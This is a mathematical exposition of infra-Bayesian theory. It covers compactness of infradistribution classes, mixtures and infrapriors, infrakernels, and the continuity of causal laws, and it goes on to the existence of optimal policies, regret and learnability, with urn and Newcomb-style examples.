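Convergence of expected values does imply convergence in distance inside a relatively compact collection. Suppose that all the hₙ lie in such a collection and that hₙ(f) converges to h(f) for every bounded continuous f, where h is an infradistribution. Every subsequence of the hₙ has a further subsequence that converges in distance to some h′. The expected values along this further subsequence converge to those of h′, so h′ = h. If the distances from hₙ to h did not tend to 0, some subsequence would stay at least a fixed positive distance from h, and none of its subsequences could converge to h, which is a contradiction. *LBIT Proofs 7* uses this argument to show that certain maps into the space of infradistributions are continuous.

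The argument also extends the result about crisp infradistributions to Polish spaces that are not compact, as long as the limit is an infradistribution. Crisp infradistributions have Lipschitz constant 1 and form a b-uniform collection, so it remains only to show that they have common almost-supports. Let K be a compact ε-almost-support of the limit h, and for some r > 0 let g(x) = min(1, d(x, K)/r). The payoff −g vanishes on K, so h(−g) ≥ −ε. For all large n, hₙ(−g) is therefore above −2ε, so no distribution in Hₙ gives more than 2ε of its weight to points at distance r or more from K. Finitely many balls of radius 2r cover the points within r of K. The finitely many earlier hₙ also have compact almost-supports, and finitely many more balls of radius 2r cover those.

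So for every ε and r, finitely many balls of radius 2r hold all but 2ε of the weight of every distribution in every Hₙ. We apply this with radii that shrink to zero and errors that add up to any total we choose. Because X is complete, the points that lie in at least one of the chosen closed balls at every stage form a compact set, which is a common almost-support. The hypotheses "the outcome is at most n" are all crisp, and their values also converge. They fail to converge in distance only because the limit, complete ignorance about a whole number, is not an infradistribution.

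### Classes of infradistributions that are compact

If X is compact, then X itself is a common support of all infradistributions on it, so only masses and b terms can prevent a collection from being relatively compact. If every minimal point of every infradistribution in a collection has mass at most Λ and b term at most B, for some fixed Λ and B ≥ 1, then the collection is relatively compact, because it satisfies the Lipschitz condition with L = Λ and cutting at B changes none of its members. This is the infradistribution counterpart of the compactness lemma for sa-measures.

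Appel and Kosoy distinguish several classes of infradistributions by their minimal points, including the crisp and sharp ones introduced earlier. An infradistribution is cohomogeneous if λ + b = 1 at every minimal point, homogeneous if b = 0 at every minimal point, and C-additive if λ = 1 at every minimal point. Equivalently, h is homogeneous if h(af) = a h(f) for every a ≥ 0, and C-additive if h(f + c) = h(f) + c for every constant c. An infradistribution that is both homogeneous and C-additive is crisp.

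| Class | Minimal points | Largest mass | Largest b | Compact when X is compact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | all distributions on one compact set, b = 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Crisp | λ = 1, b = 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Cohomogeneous | λ + b = 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Homogeneous | b = 0 | no common bound | 0 | no |
| C-additive | λ = 1 | 1 | no common bound | no |

The bounds make the first three classes relatively compact. To show that they are compact, we must also check that each class contains its limits.

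For crisp infradistributions this follows from the convergence of expected values. Each hₙ satisfies hₙ(c + af) = c + a hₙ(f) for every constant c and every a ≥ 0. Both sides converge, so the limit satisfies the equation too.

For cohomogeneous infradistributions, the sets are easier to use. Let H be the limit of cohomogeneous sets Hₙ, and let (m, b) be a minimal point of H with mass λ. Some points (mₙ, bₙ) of Hₙ converge to (m, b). If λₙ is the mass of mₙ, the minimal point below (mₙ, bₙ) is (mₙ, 1 − λₙ). These minimal points converge to (m, 1 − λ), which therefore belongs to H. Since (m, b) is minimal, b ≤ 1 − λ, and normalisation gives b ≥ 1 − λ, so b = 1 − λ.

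The distance formula for sharp infradistributions makes their space a copy of the space of non-empty compact subsets of X, with the Hausdorff distance capped at 2. That space is compact by Blaschke's theorem. Appel's proof instead shows that a distribution with some weight at a positive distance from the limiting set of outcomes cannot be a limit of distributions on the sets in the sequence, because that weight would have to move too far.

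The two counterexamples on the outcomes 0 and 1 show why the classes of homogeneous and C-additive infradistributions are not compact. The infradistributions min(f(0), n f(1)) are homogeneous, with masses up to n. The infradistributions min(f(0), f(1) + n) are C-additive, with b terms up to n. Neither sequence has a convergent subsequence. Both classes are closed, so bounding the masses in the first class, or the b terms in the second, makes it compact.

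Updating gives a reason to care about the cohomogeneous class. When an agent with a crisp hypothesis over a finite outcome space updates on an event, it assigns a payoff to the outcomes that the event excludes.

- If that payoff is 0, normalisation divides every measure by the lowest probability that any candidate gave the event. The result is homogeneous, and its masses can be very large. For example, if the first candidate gives the event probability 1/n and always pairs it with outcome 0, while the second gives it probability 1 and pairs it with outcome 1, the update produces min(f(0), n f(1)).
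- If that payoff is 1, normalisation divides by the highest probability that any candidate gave the event, so no mass exceeds 1. The result is cohomogeneous. With the same two candidates, the update produces min( f(0)/n + 1 − 1/n, f(1) ).

When the payoff on the excluded outcomes is 1, the updated hypotheses therefore all lie in one compact space, however improbable the event was under some of the candidates. The non-crisp infradistribution from the first section is also cohomogeneous, since the weights and b term of its second a-measure add up to 0.1 + 0.7 + 0.2 = 1. One can read this b term as a probability of 0.2 that no outcome is drawn and the agent receives 1.

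For any given accuracy, a compact class contains finitely many hypotheses that approximate all the others to that accuracy. For the urn, the crisp infradistributions correspond to the closed intervals inside [0, 1]. Every such interval is within 0.05 of one of the 55 intervals (including those of length zero) whose endpoints are both among 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. No finite list can approximate all the homogeneous or all the C-additive infradistributions over the same two outcomes in this way.

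## Priors and kernels built from infradistributions

A Bayesian agent averages the predictions of its hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities. An infra-Bayesian agent can do the same when its hypotheses are infradistributions. If ζ is a probability distribution over infradistributions, its mixture gives a payoff function f the value

h_ζ(f) = ∫ h(f) dζ(h),

which is the average of the worst-case values.

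For example, let each hypothesis be a closed interval [a, b] inside [0, 1] of possible probabilities of drawing a red ball, and let ζ be uniform over these intervals. The average of a is 1/3 and the average of b is 2/3. Under the mixture, a bet on red has value E[a] = 1/3, and a bet on black has value E[1 − b] = 1/3. The mixture is therefore the infradistribution for the interval [1/3, 2/3].

A mixture of crisp hypotheses is always an infradistribution. Other mixtures can fail to be one, because the masses of their a-measures may be too large on average.

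### Countable mixtures

Suppose ζ gives weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … to infradistributions h₁, h₂, … with Lipschitz constants L₁, L₂, …. Appel and Kosoy require the expected Lipschitz constant ζ₁L₁ + ζ₂L₂ + … to be finite. Since hᵢ(0) = 0, the size of hᵢ(f) is at most Lᵢ‖f‖, so the sum that defines h_ζ(f) converges. The mixture h_ζ is monotone, concave and normalised because every hᵢ is, and the expected Lipschitz constant is a Lipschitz constant for it.

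To show that the mixture has compact almost-support, take any ε > 0 and choose N so that the terms ζᵢLᵢ with i > N sum to less than ε/2. Let C be the union of compact (ε/2)-almost-supports of the first N hypotheses. If f and f′ agree on C, replacing f with f′ changes the contribution of these N hypotheses by at most (ε/2)‖f − f′‖. The contribution of the remaining hypotheses also changes by at most (ε/2)‖f − f′‖, so C is an ε-almost-support of the mixture.

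Without the condition, a mixture can give a payoff the value −∞. An example is the mixture that puts weight 2⁻ⁿ on hₙ(f) = min(f(0), 4ⁿ f(1)) for n = 1, 2, 3, …. The payoff with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = −1 has value −4ⁿ under hₙ, so hₙ contributes −2ⁿ to the average, and these contributions sum to −∞.

The mixture's values are finite when payoffs lie in [0, 1], but it is not Lipschitz even on those payoffs. A payoff of 1 on outcome 0 and 0 on outcome 1 has value 0. Raising the payoff on outcome 1 to 1/4ᵏ raises the value to 3/2ᵏ − 2/4ᵏ. For k = 5, a change of about 0.001 in the payoff changes the value by about 0.092, and the ratio of the change in value to the change in payoff grows without limit as k increases.

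### Priors on the whole space

A prior over a continuum of hypotheses needs an integral instead of a sum. The general condition follows from the results of the previous two sections.

Let L(h) be the smallest Lipschitz constant of h, which equals the supremum of the masses of the a-measures in its set H. If two infradistributions are at distance r, every a-measure in either set lies within r of an a-measure in the other, and the masses of these two a-measures differ by at most r. The values of L for the two infradistributions therefore differ by at most r, so L is continuous.

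Let ζ be a probability distribution on the space of infradistributions over a Polish space X. The mixture h_ζ is an infradistribution exactly when ∫ L(h) dζ(h) is finite.

Suppose ∫ L dζ is finite. Convergence in distance implies convergence of expected values, so for each f the map h ↦ h(f) is continuous and therefore measurable. Since |h(f)| ≤ L(h)‖f‖, the integral of this map against ζ is finite. The mixture inherits monotonicity, concavity and normalisation as before, and has Lipschitz constant ∫ L dζ.

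We still need to show that h_ζ has compact almost-supports. There may be no finite list of hypotheses with most of the weight, so we use a compact collection instead. The space of infradistributions is Polish, and every probability distribution on a Polish space is tight, so for any ε > 0 we can choose a compact collection of infradistributions such that the integral of L over the rest of the space is less than ε/2. By the compactness criterion, all members of this collection share a compact (ε/2)-almost-support C. If f and f′ agree on C, the collection and the rest of the space each contribute at most (ε/2)‖f − f′‖ to the difference between h_ζ(f) and h_ζ(f′).

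The converse uses the constant payoff −t with t > 0. The ratio −h(−t)/t is the supremum of λ − b/t over the points of H, where λ is the mass, and it rises to L(h) as t grows. By the monotone convergence theorem, −h_ζ(−t)/t then rises to ∫ L dζ. If h_ζ has a Lipschitz constant, this ratio cannot exceed it, so the integral is finite. The argument also shows that the smallest Lipschitz constant of the mixture is ∫ L dζ.

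We can also use the topology to bound how sensitive the mixture is to the prior. Suppose all the hypotheses are crisp, and let f be a 1-Lipschitz payoff with values in [−1, 1]. The map from h to h(f) is then also 1-Lipschitz with values in [−1, 1], so it is a test function on the space of hypotheses. The distance between two mixtures is therefore at most the KR distance between their priors. In the urn example, we can move each interval to the nearest of the 55 intervals with endpoints among 0.05, 0.15, …, 0.95. This replaces the uniform prior with one that has finite support and moves the mixture by at most 0.05.

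### Updating a mixture

Let ℓ(x) be the probability of an observation when the outcome is x, and let g be the payoff if the observation does not occur. For each hypothesis hᵢ, write

uᵢ(f) = hᵢ(ℓf + (1 − ℓ)g) and Pᵢ = uᵢ(1) − uᵢ(0).

The updated hypothesis is h′ᵢ(f) = (uᵢ(f) − uᵢ(0)) / Pᵢ, provided Pᵢ is positive. Since uᵢ(f) = Pᵢh′ᵢ(f) + uᵢ(0), averaging over ζ and normalising gives

updated mixture(f) = (the sum of ζᵢPᵢh′ᵢ(f)) / (the sum of ζᵢPᵢ).

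This is Bayes' rule with Pᵢ as the likelihood. The agent updates each hypothesis separately and multiplies its weight by Pᵢ.

For example, suppose someone repeatedly draws a ball from an urn and returns it. Under hypothesis A, the probability of red on each draw lies in [0.1, 0.2], whatever happened before. Under hypothesis B, it lies in [0.6, 0.9]. Each has prior weight 1/2, and the first ball is red. If the agent would have received 0 after a black ball, Pᵢ is the lowest probability of red, which is 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. B then has weight 6/7, and a bet that the second ball is also red has value 0.529. If the agent would have received 1 after a black ball, Pᵢ is the highest probability of red. B then has weight 9/11, and the bet has value 0.509.

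Updating never makes the expected Lipschitz constant infinite, because the Lipschitz constant of h′ᵢ is at most Lᵢ/Pᵢ and its new weight contains a factor Pᵢ that cancels the denominator. The failed mixture above therefore cannot result from updating a prior over crisp hypotheses. The functional min(f(0), 4ⁿ f(1)) can arise from a crisp hypothesis with Pₙ = 4⁻ⁿ, but a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ after the update would require a weight proportional to 2ⁿ before it, which is impossible because a prior's weights have a finite sum.

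### Priors that are themselves infradistributions

An agent that doesn't know which weights to put on its hypotheses can use an infradistribution Z over them as its prior. Such a prior is called an infraprior. The combined hypothesis assigns f the value Z(φ), where φ(h) = h(f) for each hypothesis h. The two-level urn hypothesis in the section on completeness is an example.

An infraprior Z needs a common Lipschitz bound Λ on the hypotheses because an infradistribution evaluates only bounded functions, whereas an ordinary prior needs only a finite average of their Lipschitz constants. With this bound, the combined hypothesis is an infradistribution. To check its almost-supports, we take a compact δ-almost-support of Z, which is a collection of hypotheses, and let C be a compact ε-almost-support that they share. If f and f′ agree on C, then h(f) and h(f′) differ by at most ε‖f − f′‖ for each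 hypothesis h in the collection and by at most Λ‖f − f′‖ for any other hypothesis. The inequality for almost-supports from *LBIT Proofs 1* then bounds the change in the combined hypothesis's value by (Lε + δΛ)‖f − f′‖, where L is the Lipschitz constant of Z. We can make the factor Lε + δΛ as small as we like by choosing δ first and then ε.

*LBIT Proofs 6* derives the update rule for a crisp infraprior over a countable list of hypotheses. In the notation above, the updated value of f is

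( Z(Pᵢh′ᵢ(f) + uᵢ(0)) − Z(uᵢ(0)) ) / ( Z(uᵢ(1)) − Z(uᵢ(0)) ).

If Z is an ordinary prior, it is linear, so the terms uᵢ(0) cancel in the numerator and the rule reduces to the previous one. Otherwise these terms remain, because the worst choice of weights can depend on how well each hypothesis does when the observation does not occur.

Suppose that in the last example the agent knows only that the prior probability q of hypothesis A lies in [0.3, 0.7], and that it would have received 0 after a black ball. After a red ball, the infraprior gives a bet that the next ball is black a value of 0.264. Updating each q separately would give values from 0.147, for q = 0.3, to 0.296, for q = 0.7. The infraprior's value is higher than 0.147 because it divides every candidate's contribution by 0.25, the lowest probability of a red ball under q = 0.7, whereas updating q = 0.3 alone divides by 0.45, the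 lowest probability of a red ball under that prior.

If the agent would instead have received 1 after a black ball, the same bet has value 0.161, and a bet on another red ball has value 0.557. Updating q = 0.3 on its own, the candidate that made the red ball most probable, gives the same two values. Appel considers updating with a payoff of 1 on the excluded outcomes more sensible when the agent no longer cares about them. With a payoff of 0 on those outcomes, candidates that made the observation improbable tend to determine the values.

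### Infrakernels

In many applications, the infradistribution depends on something such as the current state of a system or an agent's action. An infrakernel K from X to Y assigns to each point x of X an infradistribution K(x) over Y, subject to three conditions.

- **Boundedness.** All the K(x) have a common Lipschitz constant.
- **Pointwise convergence.** If xₙ converges to x, then K(xₙ)(f) converges to K(x)(f) for every bounded continuous f.
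- **Shared almost-supports.** For every compact set C in X and every ε > 0, some compact set in Y is an ε-almost-support of K(x) for all x in C.

The semidirect product of an infradistribution h over X and an infrakernel K is a joint hypothesis about x and y. Its value for a payoff f(x, y) is h(g), where g(x) is the value that K(x) gives to f(x, y) as a function of y. If f depends only on y, this is the operation K∗ used for Markov chains in the section on completeness. In the first two-state chain there, the lowest probability of changing state is 0.1 from state 0 and 0.3 from state 1. Under the stationary hypothesis, the probability of state 1 is at least 1/7, so a bet that pays 1 if the next step changes the state has value 0.1 + 0.2/7, or about 0.129.

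The conditions ensure that h can evaluate g. Since K is bounded, g is bounded. Pointwise convergence is not enough to make g continuous, because the payoff as a function of y also changes with x. For example, if x = 1/n, then sin(xy) tends to 0 uniformly on every bounded interval of y as n grows, but it still equals 1 at y = nπ/2. Shared almost-supports make the effect of such distant values of y arbitrarily small.

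Shared almost-supports do not follow from the other two conditions. Let x range over 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, let the outcomes be the whole numbers, and set

K(0)(f) = f(0) and K(1/n)(f) = min(f(0), f(n) + n).

All Lipschitz constants are 1, and for any bounded f the values K(1/n)(f) eventually equal f(0). But combining K with complete ignorance about x gives the minimum of f(n) + n over all whole numbers n. This functional is not an infradistribution, as shown in the section on non-compact spaces.

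If every K(x) is an ordinary probability distribution, pointwise convergence alone makes K an infrakernel, because the Lipschitz constants are all 1 and Prokhorov's criterion provides the shared almost-supports. Such a K is a Feller-continuous Markov kernel in the standard sense. Pointwise convergence is also enough if every K(x) is crisp, because crisp infradistributions whose values converge to those of an infradistribution also converge in distance.

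Appel and Kosoy prove that updating a semidirect product of h and K gives another semidirect product, of some h′ and K′, where K′(x) is the update of K(x). Even if the Lipschitz constants of K(x) are bounded, those of K′(x) can grow without limit as x approaches points where the observation is very improbable under K(x). The product is still an infradistribution because h′ gives these points little weight, much as a countable mixture can include components with large Lipschitz constants if their weights are small.

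### Infrakernels as continuous maps

Infrakernels are the bounded continuous maps into the space of infradistributions, if we also require b-uniformity. Appel and Kosoy came up with the idea of an infrakernel well before they had a distance between infradistributions, which allowed them to consider this characterization.

**Proposition 48.** A map K from X to the infradistributions over Y is bounded and continuous in the infra-KR distance if and only if it is an infrakernel and, for every compact set C in X, the collection of all K(x) with x in C is b-uniform.

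Here "bounded" means that there is a number R such that |K(x)(f)| ≤ R · max(1, Li(f), ‖f‖) for all x and all bounded Lipschitz f.

Suppose K is bounded and continuous. As in the proof of the mixture criterion, taking constant payoffs −t with large t shows that no mass in any K(x) exceeds R, so R is a common Lipschitz constant. Convergence in distance implies convergence of expected values, which gives pointwise convergence. Since K is continuous, it sends a compact set C to a compact collection of infradistributions, which has shared almost-supports and is b-uniform by the compactness criterion.

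Conversely, suppose K is an infrakernel with the b-uniformity property and xₙ converges to x. The points xₙ together with x form a compact set, so the infradistributions K(xₙ) have a common Lipschitz constant, share almost-supports and are b-uniform. They therefore form a relatively compact collection. Since their expected values also converge to those of K(x), K(xₙ) converges to K(x) in distance. K is bounded because the size of K(x)(f) is at most the common Lipschitz constant times ‖f‖.

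The example min(f(0), f(1) + n) from the previous section shows that we cannot omit b-uniformity. On the points 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, let K(1/n) be this infradistribution and let K(0)(f) = f(0). K is an infrakernel because the Lipschitz constants are 1, the outcome space is finite, and K(1/n)(f) converges to K(0)(f) for each f. But K(1/n) stays at distance 1 from K(0), so K is not continuous. Boundedness matters only when X is not compact. For example, on the positive integers, the map sending n to min(f(0), n f(1)) is continuous but unbounded.

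Appel favours adding b-uniformity to the definition of an infrakernel because the condition excludes little of practical interest. An infrakernel satisfies it if one bound, however large, applies to the b terms of the minimal points of every K(x). He suspects that a different topology could make the condition unnecessary but would complicate several other conditions.

### Lower semicontinuity instead of continuity

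In 2021, Appel weakened pointwise convergence to lower semicontinuity. The value K(x)(f) may now drop suddenly at a point, but it may not jump up:

K(x)(f) ≤ lim inf K(xₙ)(f) whenever xₙ converges to x.

No infrakernel in the earlier sense can describe a sensor that reports 0 when x is negative and 1 when x is positive, because the report jumps at x = 0. A lower semicontinuous infrakernel can, if K(0)(f) = min(f(0), f(1)), which represents complete ignorance of the report at x = 0. For credal sets over a compact space, lower semicontinuity for every continuous f is equivalent to continuity in the Scott topology, which means that when xₙ converges to x, K(xₙ) eventually lies inside every open set around K(x).

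Appel wanted to compose infinitely many kernels even when their values jump, and found that lower semicontinuity is enough for this. Updating gives an example of a kernel whose values jump. Suppose payoffs lie in [0, 1] and an agent learns that the outcome is in a closed set A. The natural kernel for this leaves points of A where they are and gives every payoff the value 1 at all other points:

K(x)(f) = f(x) if x is in A, and 1 otherwise.

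Combining an infradistribution with this kernel gives its update on A, before normalisation, with a payoff of 1 on the excluded outcomes. If points outside A converge to a point x in A, the value can drop from 1 to f(x), which lower semicontinuity allows and continuity does not. The constant value 1 comes from the zero measure with b = 1, which is not an infradistribution because it assigns the value 1 to the payoff 0. Appel therefore also relaxed normalisation to h(0) ≥ 0 and called the resulting objects inframeasures. Such kernels appear when a hypothesis about complete histories must depend on an agent's actions, and an action that contradicts the history leads to the constant value 1.

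An infradistribution must now evaluate functions that are only lower semicontinuous. This is possible because each such function f, if it has a lower bound, is the limit of an increasing sequence of bounded continuous functions f₁ ≤ f₂ ≤ …, and h(fₙ) converges to the infimum of m(f) + b over H. To prove this, let (mₙ, bₙ) be a point of H that attains h(fₙ). If the values h(fₙ) are unbounded, the infimum is infinite too. Otherwise the bₙ are bounded, and a subsequence of the points converges to some (m, b) in H. For any fixed k and all n ≥ k,

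mₙ(fₖ) + bₙ ≤ mₙ(fₙ) + bₙ = h(fₙ).

Letting n grow gives m(fₖ) + b ≤ lim h(fₙ), and then letting k grow gives m(f) + b ≤ lim h(fₙ). The infimum satisfies the opposite inequality because fₙ ≤ f.

The sequence has to be increasing. Let h express complete ignorance about a number in [0, 1], and let fₙ be 1 everywhere except for a narrow V-shaped dip to 0 at 1/2ⁿ. These functions converge to 1 at every point, but h(fₙ) = 0 for every n.

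Composition also preserves lower semicontinuity. If g is the limit of an increasing sequence of continuous functions gₖ, then K(x)(g) is the supremum of the values K(x)(gₖ). Each of these is lower semicontinuous in x, so their supremum is too.

Appel adds two requirements for composing infinitely many kernels into a hypothesis about an infinite sequence. Each K(x) must have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, because the constants can multiply, and composing n kernels with constant 2 could give a constant of 2ⁿ. Each K(x) must also satisfy K(x)(c) ≥ c for every constant payoff c. The construction evaluates a payoff after n stages by assuming the worst continuation within fixed compact sets. The second requirement keeps these values from falling by more than a small error as n grows, so they converge. The December 2020 version of the theorem required K(x)(c) = c, which rules out the constant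 value 1.

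## Continuity, optimal policies and learnability

The space of policies is compact, so if a hypothesis assigns infradistributions to policies continuously, some policy achieves the best worst-case value. Compactness does not determine whether an agent can learn which of several hypotheses holds.

### Policies, destinies and causal laws

At each step t = 0, 1, 2, … the agent chooses an action from a finite set and then receives an observation from another finite set. A history is a finite sequence of action-observation pairs, and a destiny is an infinite one. For a fixed number γ between 0 and 1, the distance between two destinies is γᵗ, where t is the first step at which they differ. With γ = 0.9, the distance is 1 if they differ at step 0 and 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005, if they first differ at step 50.

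A deterministic policy fixes the agent's past actions, so it only has to specify an action for each finite sequence of observations. The distance between two policies is again γᵗ, where t is now the first step at which they choose different actions after the same observations.

The spaces of policies and destinies are both compact. There are only finitely many ways to act in the first n steps, for example 128 in the first three steps with two actions and two observations. So in any infinite sequence of policies, infinitely many act alike at step 0, infinitely many of those also act alike at step 1, and so on. Picking one policy from each of these groups, each later in the sequence than the last, gives a convergent subsequence. The same argument works for destinies, because each step has only finitely many possible action-observation pairs. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding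 Infra-Bayesianism* also covers policies that choose actions at random, using Tychonoff's theorem that a product of compact spaces is compact.

An environment μ gives a probability distribution for the next observation after each history and action. Together with a policy π, it determines a probability distribution over destinies, which we write μ(π). A set E of environments defines a crisp causal law Λ, which assigns to each policy π the smallest credal set Λ(π) that contains μ(π) for every μ in E.

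For example, suppose the agent draws a ball from one of two urns at each step and then returns it. The share of red balls in the left urn may change between draws but stays in [0.2, 0.5], and the share in the right urn is exactly 0.3. The law assigns a single distribution to the policy "always draw from the right" and a large credal set to "always draw from the left".

A belief function assigns to each policy an infradistribution over destinies. Crisp causal laws are the belief functions that arise from sets of environments. Other belief functions can describe an environment that responds to the policy itself, for instance by predicting what the agent would do later.

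### Causal laws are continuous

By the continuity theorem, if two policies π and π′ agree before step T, then for every crisp causal law Λ, the Hausdorff distance between Λ(π) and Λ(π′), based on the KR distance, is at most γᵀ.

To prove this, we group the destinies by their first T action-observation pairs. For any environment μ in E, the distributions μ(π) and μ(π′) give each group the same probability, because the policies act alike before step T. Destinies in the same group are at most γᵀ apart, so a 1-Lipschitz test function varies by at most γᵀ within a group. Its expected values under μ(π) and μ(π′) therefore differ by at most γᵀ, so the KR distance between μ(π) and μ(π′) is at most γᵀ.

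The bound γᵀ holds for all environments in E at once, as the Hausdorff distance requires. Any mixture of the distributions μ(π) is within γᵀ of the mixture of the distributions μ(π′) with the same weights. By compactness, this also holds for limits of mixtures. Every point of Λ(π) is therefore within γᵀ of Λ(π′), and vice versa.

The theorem would be false for total variation. Suppose the environment returns each action as the observation, so that every policy produces a single destiny. Two policies that first differ at step 50 then produce point masses at different destinies. The total variation distance between these is 2, while their KR distance is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9. The policies "switch to the other action at step n" converge to "never switch" as n grows, but their total variation distance from it stays at 2.

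Gelb's exposition introduces the Hausdorff distance between credal sets using total variation, but its proofs use KR. Both choices give the same convergent sequences for distributions over a finite set, but continuity requires KR for distributions over destinies.

The choice also affects which sets are closed. Let dₙ be the destiny produced by switching at step n, and d the destiny produced by never switching. The distributions on d₁, d₂, … form a convex set that is closed in total variation. Suppose the loss is 1 minus the distance to d, so it equals 1 − γⁿ at dₙ. Its expected value over this set comes arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it. Closing the set in the KR distance adds the point mass at d, where the loss is 1, so a worst case exists.

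### Optimal policies exist

Learning theory usually works with losses instead of payoffs. A loss function L assigns each destiny a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 minus its payoff, and the worst case for the agent is then the highest expected loss:

V(π) = the maximum of m(L) over all m in Λ(π).

The standard choice is the discounted loss

L_γ = (1 − γ)(ℓ₀ + γℓ₁ + γ²ℓ₂ + …),

where ℓₜ is the loss at step t, which lies between 0 and 1 and may depend on everything up to that step. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1. If two destinies agree before step T, their total losses differ by at most (1 − γ)(γᵀ + γᵀ⁺¹ + …) = γᵀ. The discounted loss is therefore 1-Lipschitz when the same γ defines the distance between destinies.

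By the continuity theorem, the worst-case expected losses V(π) and V(π′) differ by at most γᵀ when π and π′ act alike before step T. With γ = 0.9, changing the agent's plans for step 50 and later changes this loss by at most about 0.005. V is continuous on the compact space of policies, so it attains a minimum, and any policy that attains it is optimal.

V is also continuous when L is continuous but not Lipschitz. If policies πₙ converge to π, then Λ(πₙ) converges to Λ(π) in distance, so the worst-case value of every continuous function converges too.

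Appel allows the loss function to vary continuously with the policy, which could be useful for agents that learn their preferences over time. If L changes by at most δ at every destiny, the worst-case expected loss changes by at most δ, so V remains continuous.

An agent with several candidate laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … and prior weights ζ₁, ζ₂, … minimises the average ζ₁V₁(π) + ζ₂V₂(π) + … of the worst-case losses. For the discounted loss, two policies that act alike before step T also differ in this average by at most γᵀ. An optimal policy for the prior therefore exists, and the set of optimal policies is closed.

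For a single environment, *Proof Section to an Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* proves the existence of an optimal policy by cutting off the total loss after finitely many steps. It also shows that some deterministic policy is optimal even if the agent may randomise, because a random policy's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of deterministic ones.

This last result fails for sets of environments. Suppose the agent has to guess a hidden bit about which it knows nothing, and loses 1 if it is wrong. Either fixed guess has a worst-case loss of 1, but guessing by tossing a fair coin has an expected loss of 1/2 whatever the bit is. In infra-Bayesian theory, policies remain deterministic and tossing the coin is an additional action, whose outcome becomes part of the observation. If the coin may be biased or influenced by the environment, the law can include environments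 in which this happens. If the agent can choose a coin of any bias, the set of actions is infinite but still compact.

### Environments that respond to the policy

For crisp causal laws, continuity follows from the definition, because an environment reacts only to actions the agent has already taken. A belief function that describes a predictor may be discontinuous, and then an optimal policy may not exist.

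Suppose the agent can stop at any step from 1 onwards. At step 0, a predictor examines the agent's policy and finds the earliest step n at which it would stop after some sequence of observations. The predictor then runs a lottery in which the agent wins a prize of 1 with probability 1 − 1/n. If the policy would never stop, the agent wins nothing. Making n larger always raises the expected payoff, 1 − 1/n, but never stopping gives 0, so no policy is optimal.

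The button example in the first section had the same payoffs, but there they were a discontinuous function of the history. Here the payoff depends only on the first observation, so it is continuous, and the discontinuity is in the belief function. The policies "stop at step n" converge to "never stop". Their probabilities of winning tend to 1, but "never stop" wins with probability 0. Destinies with different first observations are at distance 1, so the KR distance between the distributions for "stop at step n" and "never stop" is at least 1 − 1/n.

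Appel and Kosoy exclude such cases by requiring belief functions to be Hausdorff-continuous, meaning that the set of a-measures assigned to a policy varies continuously with the policy in the Hausdorff distance. In the August 2020 theory, upper completion added measures of arbitrarily large mass, which could be far apart even for similar policies, so Appel imposed the condition only on the part of each set where λ + b stays below a bound. With the December convention, the condition can apply to the whole set. By the results on convergence of expectations, the value of any continuous payoff is then continuous in the policy, and an optimal policy exists.

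The condition still allows many predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts a large prize in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take just that box and not the smaller prize beside it. Suppose the agent faces this choice every round. Appel points out that the condition allows a predictor that fills the box only if the agent will take one box in each of the next 100 rounds, because changing the policy at round one million then has no effect before about round 999,900. A predictor that requires the agent to take one box in every future round violates the condition, because a single deviation, however late, changes what happens now.

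A set of predictors can violate Hausdorff-continuity even if each predictor responds continuously to the policy. Let predictor k fill a single box at step 0 exactly when the policy would take one box in round k. If the policy always takes one box, every predictor fills the box. If the policy deviates only in round n, predictor n leaves the box empty. These deviating policies converge to "always take one box" as n grows, but each of their credal sets contains a distribution under which the box is empty. That distribution is at distance at least 1 from every distribution in the limit policy's credal set, because the box is full under all of those.

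*Proofs Section 2.3 (Updates, Decision Theory)* requires the environments in a set to share a modulus of continuity. This means that for every ε there is a single T such that, under every environment in the set, any two policies that act the same before step T give distributions within ε of each other. Each continuous environment has such a T of its own because the space of policies is compact. Appel shows that when the environments share a modulus, the belief function is Hausdorff-continuous.

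Optimal policies exist even without the shared modulus if each environment in the set responds continuously to the policy. The worst-case payoff is then an infimum of continuous functions of the policy. Such an infimum can jump up in the limit but not down, so it attains a maximum on a compact space. In the example, always taking one box is optimal and guarantees a full box.

But without the shared modulus, planning for finitely many rounds may achieve nothing. A policy that takes one box for the first million rounds and then deviates once has a worst-case payoff of 0, because predictor 1,000,001 may be the real one. Hausdorff-continuity ensures that planning finitely many steps is enough to come within ε of the optimal value, whatever the agent does afterwards. Appel also uses it to prove that a belief function's values on complete policies and its values on finite plans determine each other.

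### Regret and learnability

The regret of a policy on a law is the amount by which its worst-case expected loss is above the lowest possible one:

Reg(π, Λ, L) = V(π) − the minimum of V over all policies.

The minimum exists by the results above, and regret lies between 0 and 1. In the example with two urns, let the loss be 1 for a black ball and 0 for a red one. Always drawing from the right urn has an expected loss of 0.7 and a regret of 0, because the left urn could give an expected loss of 0.8. The regret is 0 even if the left urn's share of red balls is always 0.5. A policy with low regret has to match what the law guarantees, but it need not learn that the environment is more favourable than that.

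A countable class of laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … is learnable if there are policies π_γ, one for each γ, such that for every i

Reg(π_γ, Λᵢ, L_γ) → 0 as γ → 1.

As γ approaches 1, later steps count for more, so the agent can explore for longer without losing much overall. It must eventually do almost as well on each law as an agent that knew from the start which law applied.

Suppose that under law A the share of red balls can vary between draws but stays in [0.6, 0.8] for the left urn and in [0.2, 0.4] for the right urn, and that law B swaps the two ranges. If γ = 0.9999, the agent can draw 100 times from the left urn, stay with it if at least 50 of the balls were red, and otherwise switch to the right urn for good.

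Under either law, the agent chooses the wrong urn with probability at most 0.028. A draw from the wrong urn raises the worst-case expected loss from 0.4 to 0.8. The first 100 steps have a total weight of about 0.01 in the discounted loss, so exploration adds at most 0.004 to the regret. The risk of choosing the wrong urn adds at most 0.011, so the regret is at most 0.015 under each law. If the number of exploratory draws grows like 1/√(1 − γ) as γ → 1, both terms tend to 0, so the class is learnable.

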